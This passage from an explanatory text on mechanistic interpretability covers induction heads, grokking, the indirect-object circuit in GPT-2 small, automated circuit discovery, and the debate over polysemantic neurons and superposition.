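where $x$ is a token's embedding and $p$ marks the matrices of the previous-token head. The term should be large when the current token is the same as the token before position $t'$. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because an earlier head changes a later head's keys. In principle, an earlier head could also change a later head's queries or values. Induction heads of this design need at least two layers, since the stream at " sat" contains nothing about " cat" until some head has copied it there.

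To test this account, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token. The researchers also tested the weights. If the account is correct, the output-value circuit should copy tokens, and the query-key circuit, traced through the previous-token head, should match tokens with themselves. The matrices for both circuits should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head.

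These tests confirm the mechanism but don't rule out that the heads do other things too. In the small model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, the mechanism accounted for less than half of the induction heads' effect.

### Induction heads appear suddenly during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how induction heads form in 34 transformers. Weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLPs, so the team defined an induction head by its behaviour. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and it must raise the attended token's logit. A head that does both counts as an induction head even if nobody has traced its mechanism.

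The team wanted to know whether these heads account for in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it with the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{average loss at token 50} - \text{average loss at token 500}$$

In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or much in-context learning.

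Individual predictions changed as expected. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at finishing " The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting " Potter" after " Mrs", because " Dursley" had followed " Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear at the same time may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

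$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a head can match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they did with ordinary keys.

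The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. The score measures how much better the model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, so it rises when damage to the model's ordinary predictions leaves more for context to improve.

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models. They describe their ablation evidence as only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on their largest models. Another weakness is that the score can stay at 0.4 for the rest of training while the mechanism behind it changes.

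### Modular addition, from memorising to computing

An induction head is one mechanism in a model that does many other things, but researchers can try to explain nearly everything that a network trained only on addition does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

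The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions, its accuracy on those unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network used what Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock algorithm. For several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines. The attention and MLP parts multiply these to get the cosine of the summed angle, as the Clock algorithm requires, and also its sine:

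$$\sin w_k(a+b) = \cos w_k a \sin w_k b + \sin w_k a \cos w_k b$$

The output weights then use a further identity to score each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b) \cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b) \sin w_k c$$

For a given candidate, $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so this last step only requires a weighted sum. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

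The network needs more than one frequency because a single one barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. It used $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. A candidate that is 8 away from the correct sum scores 0.998 at $k = 14$, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, but −0.99 at $k = 35$. If all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and this candidate about 1.4.

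### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, to the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits were close to a combination of ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies.

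They then found that a single wave of the predicted form, $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$, explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in what the neurons supplied along each of those ten directions. Most individual neurons also fit the account, since a simple formula using one frequency explained more than 85% of the activity of each of 433 of the 512 neurons.

The periodic patterns could have been a by-product, so the researchers removed parts of the computation to check. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out had been slightly hurting performance. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

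This case is unusually complete because the researchers could check every possible input, read the algorithm from the weights, and confirm it by ablation. The analysis took a lot of manual work, though, and the network does only one task.

### What happens before the jump

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies and a constant in the logits, and measured how well the network did. For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured performance on the training questions. A network that has merely memorised its answers should hardly depend on those frequencies, so its excluded loss should stay low.

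| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's test results hardly changed, but it relied more and more on the general algorithm to answer the training questions. The sudden improvement came only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost its memorised answers.

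The researchers attribute both changes to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. The general algorithm solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks did not grok. Given enough training data, the networks improved on both sets of questions at the same time.

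Later work supports this explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set of questions. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists several studies that found grokking in deep networks other than transformers.

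The experiment interests safety researchers because it suggests they might be able to see a new ability form before it affects behaviour. It doesn't provide a way to do this yet. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network's frequencies to compute either measure for earlier checkpoints, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small

Networks trained on one task are much tidier than language models. Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda later reused to compare ways of patching. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is " Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object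 of "gave". A simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Over 100,000 examples, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes " Mary" about 35 times as probable as " John", but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts. A stricter rule for success might explain much of this gap, because " Mary" can be more probable than " John" and still less probable than a word such as " the".

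Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards with path patching. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Position where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
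| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
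| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. For all three, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

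The S-inhibition heads could reduce attention to "John" by passing on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. The team tested this by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped lowered it to −0.99, so the model now favored " John". Both signals matter, but position matters more. In effect, the heads act as pointers, passing on the location of a piece of information instead of its content.

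In this circuit, the induction heads mostly help to locate the first "John", whereas in the toy models they predicted the next token of a repeated sequence. A researcher who identified them from their behaviour on random tokens and assumed that they do the same thing everywhere would have misread this circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads contribute more to the right answer than any others.

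Other heads had made up for the loss, an effect that researchers call self-repair. Path patching on the damaged model revealed heads that had previously contributed little and now did much of the copying. The researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others have more varied attention patterns. The negative name movers also worked less strongly against the right answer, and one began to favour it.

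Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Self-repair means that ablation can seriously understate a component's role. For example, a researcher who had only the 5% figure would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

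The backup heads also raise the question of when a list of components is good enough. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. To apply these criteria, they ran the circuit by itself, replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average. They averaged over similar sentences with three different names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ that of the circuit $C$ alone.

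A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it reached 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler 13-head circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better, even though it leaves out known parts of the mechanism.

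Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when both suffer the same damage. For every set of components $K$ in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. For example, let $K$ be the three name movers. The full model does nearly as well without them because it still has its backups. The 13-head circuit has no backups, so it does far worse. This difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

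Nobody can test every $K$, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The 26-head circuit passed when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one component at a time. The gap then reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model has some other way of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

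Minimality guards against the opposite error, unnecessary components. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The test includes the set $K$ because some heads are redundant. Removing a backup head from the intact circuit may change nothing, but removing it should matter once the name movers are gone. Every component passed, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of its original value.

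The results on the three criteria are therefore mixed for a circuit that people often cite as a success, and researchers have since questioned how much to trust faithfulness scores. The account also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

The circuit did help the team predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the mention of John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. With this addition, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. The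 researchers concede that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Automated circuit search

Finding 26 heads by hand took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the clean and corrupted prompts, and the level of detail. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections between them. It then removes edges one at a time:

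1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Choose one edge that leads into this node, and replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.
4. If the replacement has made the mismatch worse by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
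5. Repeat this for the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the graph towards the input.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_y p_G(y) \ln \frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph, and $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. As an invented example, suppose the divergence is currently 0.20 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05. An edge is removed if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.21, because the increase is less than $\tau$, but kept if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.40. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

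Conmy and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks for which people had already found circuits. One task came from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), in which Hanna, Liu and Variengien prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A valid ending is a two-digit number above 32. The researchers added up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracted those of the invalid ones. The difference was 81.7%, so the model strongly favours valid years. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid.

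In the circuit the researchers found by hand, seven attention heads attend to the last two digits of the starting year and bring that information to the final position. The MLPs in the last four layers use it to raise the probability of later years. When these paths received the real prompt and everything else received the corrupted one, the score was still 72.7%. When the researchers swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model favoured impossible years.

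ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on this task. All 68 belonged to the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This is a strong result for a search with no human guidance, but it comes from one choice of settings. The researchers also varied the threshold and calculated a score based on both the correct edges found and the wrong edges included, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.853 on the greater-than task. When they replaced the divergence with the task's own measure of success, it scored 0.461, slightly worse than chance.

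The algorithm also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Removing them improves performance, so a search for components that preserve performance is likely to discard them. ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds when it used the divergence as its measure.

Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits people found probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones, so an algorithm scored against them could lose points for a correct answer. Famous circuits are an even weaker test for language models that act as interpretability researchers, because the answer may already be in their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that describes the indirect-object circuit with its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and lists head numbers, although it credits the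 work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

ACDC returns a list of connections, but a person still has to work out what the components do. For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output. The heads mostly raised the logit of the starting year. Two of the four MLPs raised the logits of exactly the years after it, and the last MLP raised those of roughly the next fifty years, which is consistent with few wars lasting longer than that.

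## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years ends in four MLPs with 12,288 neurons in total. Hanna and colleagues worked out what each MLP as a whole does to the logits, and the natural next step would be to explain the individual neurons. For years this looked nearly hopeless because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

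*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The best-known case in an image model is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are awkward to work with. A monitor that used the language model neuron to detect Korean text would also flag bibliographies, and ablating the neuron to study Korean would also disturb how the model handles citations.

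### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all, which is far too many for people to read through. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation at every token and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 saw only the explanation and guessed the neuron's activations, token by token. The score measured how well the guesses $s$ tracked the real activations $a$, using their correlation:

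$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(s - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum (s - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 at a token in a citation, 8 at a Korean word, and 0 at two other tokens. The explanation "academic citations" leads to the guesses 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0.58. The explanation is right about the citation but misses the neuron's response to the Korean word.

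Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above the team's chosen threshold. A neuron with a single meaning could still score low if GPT-4 explained it poorly or guessed badly from a good explanation, so 1.7% is not necessarily the share of neurons with a single meaning.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition has been the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network may need to represent many more features than it has neurons. If it represents each feature as a direction instead of a single neuron, it can fit in extra features by letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another. But two random directions in it are typically only about 2 degrees away from a right angle, so it has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles.

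Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. This matters less when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. A passage of Korean text rarely contains an HTTP request, so a network can let those two features overlap with few errors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks learn to do this. They made up data in which the true features are known. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

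$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance of a feature stands for how much a real network would gain from knowing it.

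### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one hidden dimension, the network has two sensible options. It can represent the first feature and always output the average for the second, or it can represent both in opposite directions, which gives $h = x_1 - x_2$. Its outputs are then $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.7. If both features are active, with values of 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4. Packing therefore causes errors only when both features are active at the same time.

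Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. If the two features are equally important, the average loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for keeping one and $p^2/3$ for packing both:

| How often each feature is active | Loss if the network keeps one | Loss if it packs both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Packing wins once $p$ falls below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature has importance $I$ and the first has importance 1, the condition becomes

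$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

so a feature that is a tenth as important deserves a place only if the features are active less than 16% of the time. A network gains little from an unimportant feature, and packing it in damages the important one whenever the two collide.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features with two hidden dimensions, it behaved as this arithmetic suggests. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparser features, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the features were sparser still, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

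Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If feature 1 is active at 1 and all directions have length 1, the dot products with the five directions, going round the pentagon, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0. To remove the two values of 0.31, the network can use a negative constant in $b$. This also lowers the output for feature 1, so the network compensates with longer directions. Squared lengths of 1.45 and a constant of −0.45 give an output of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. The correction isn't perfect, because a feature active at only 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

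The network can output the wrong feature when two are active at once. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1. They lie 144 degrees apart, with feature 2 halfway between them, so their sum points in the direction of feature 2. With the settings above, the network outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for both features that are present. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, any particular pair coincides only once in 10,000 inputs on average, so this error adds little to the average training loss.

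Larger versions did the same. One had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the network represented only the five most important. As sparsity increased, it began to represent more, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions. The features' directions tended to form regular shapes, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, at any sparsity.

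These experiments show that a network can learn superposition in a fairly natural setting. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result extends to real networks. The hidden layer $h$ also has no activation function, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. To show that superposition makes MLP neurons polysemantic, researchers need evidence from networks whose neurons have an activation function.

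### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things in a network that has room for every feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. The simplest is that the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "Korean text" ($x_1$) and "citation" ($x_2$) like this:

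$$a_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first neuron looks polysemantic because it is active for both Korean text and citations. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are orthogonal, so adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ recovers $x_1$ exactly.

The second way is a nonlinear code, for instance one in which a moderate activation means one thing and a strong activation means another. The third is a network that has no separate features and builds its answers by combining activations. The right tool depends on the cause. Rotating the axes would fix the example above, but superposition requires a list of more directions than there are neurons. Researchers build such lists with sparse autoencoders, and much of the field moved to them on the assumption that superposition was the main cause.

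### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata rejected that explanation, which he had helped propose. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic examples of superposition.

In one of these examples, the cat-and-car neuron, Cammarata looked at the images again and saw that they shared a V shape. The same neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In a revision two weeks later, he clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

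His alternative cause is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic. If recursive generalization is the cause, the grouping is a clue to how the network works, because the network puts together things it treats as similar. Superposition groups things because they rarely occur together, so the grouping carries almost no information.

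The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they respond to unrelated things.

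Whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends heavily on who is judging, because people are good at finding links after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which come from Italy. A determined reader could find a link like this in almost any list. A link becomes convincing when it predicts new cases. The "V shape" explanation passes a modest test of this kind, because the neuron it describes also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

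### How Goodfire measured language models

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in the Qwen models differ from those in GPT-2, because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream $h$:

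$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a curve similar to GPT-2's activation function. The second factor can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron's activation can be too, and the two extremes can play different roles.

Cammarata describes the percentages as rough. They depend on whether weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to the ship, but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the small sets of neurons he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one.

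In November, Goodfire published more systematic measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested whether weak activations matter. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of its expert neuron activations on every run of the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a reason to concentrate on strong activations when explaining a neuron, though a small average increase in loss can hide large effects on a few inputs.

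They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each representing a distinct role the neuron plays. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI research agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

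- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Synthesis.** A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

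Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western American state, because random passages seldom mention any of them. The simulation test is harder to pass, but its 73% is a share of a ceiling that may be lower than the total damage. If the ceiling were 80% of the damage (an invented figure), the predictions would have repaired 58% of the total damage. Synthesis shows that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not what else the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

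### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata compares his estimate with the 1.7% from 2023, and the contrast helped make the essay famous. But thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, that the two figures are not directly comparable. The most informative comparison comes from GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata re-examined with modern AI tools. He found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times.

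| | GPT-2 XL in 2023 | GPT-2 XL in 2026 | Qwen3-32B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles of neurons |
| How many | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Criterion | GPT-4's guesses correlate with real activations above a threshold | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

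The weights of GPT-2 XL have not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different criterion. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The further rise to 90% may reflect a cleaner model, but counting each pole separately could also contribute. That method counts a neuron with one function at each pole as two successes, while the older method counts it as one neuron with two functions.

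Earlier work had already shown how much the criterion matters. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model, and for 60% after a change to the activation function. That standard is much easier to meet than a high correlation. The same summary warned that the change might have made other features harder to find, which is a risk whenever the share of readable neurons rises.

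### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that the V-shape neuron fires for cats and for cars. An auditor can't tell from this neuron alone whether the input contains a cat.

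Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, would still apply with a better definition. A neuron can take part in many computations, so understanding some of what it does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another neuron that is equally harmless on its own. Goodfire's work on modes partly addresses this by studying how neurons interact, but short descriptions of strong activations can't rule out a rare dangerous combination.

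Others think the essay promises too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how millions of them together produce an answer.

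The evidence so far suggests only that the old examples were weaker than the field believed, and that short descriptions correctly predict the strong activations of many neurons. Toy models still show that superposition is possible, and it would remain in the residual stream even if every neuron had exactly one job. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 MLP neurons write into 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

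### If larger models are easier to read

Cammarata also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. This would complicate the usual advice to learners, because although a small model has fewer neurons to study, each would cover a broader concept and take more effort to describe. A learner working on a confusing neuron in GPT-2 small might be studying a problem that is less common in the models that matter most for safety.

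There is little evidence for this in language models. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B differ in architecture and training data as well as in size, and Cammarata counted their neurons differently. His InceptionV1 experiments isolate the effect of size, but InceptionV1 is an image model, and even its smallest versions were legible.

Someone starting with a small model has reason to be slower to call a neuron polysemantic. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both turned out to involve "pr". A learner can run a similar check by writing down what the inputs might have in common, then testing that guess on new text that should activate the neuron and on similar text that should not.

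## Can a model's activity be split into readable parts?

The residual stream has no neurons, so Cammarata's claim that people can read neurons one at a time doesn't apply to it. Its coordinates are arbitrary, so researchers have to find the meaningful directions before they can list its contents. A linear probe finds one direction for a property that somebody has already labelled, while a sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of directions at once without labels.

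### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy another model's activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

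Each entry in the list is a latent. Its activation is $f_i$, and its direction $d_i$ is a vector of length 1. The directions together form the dictionary, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that each one matches something the model represents.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

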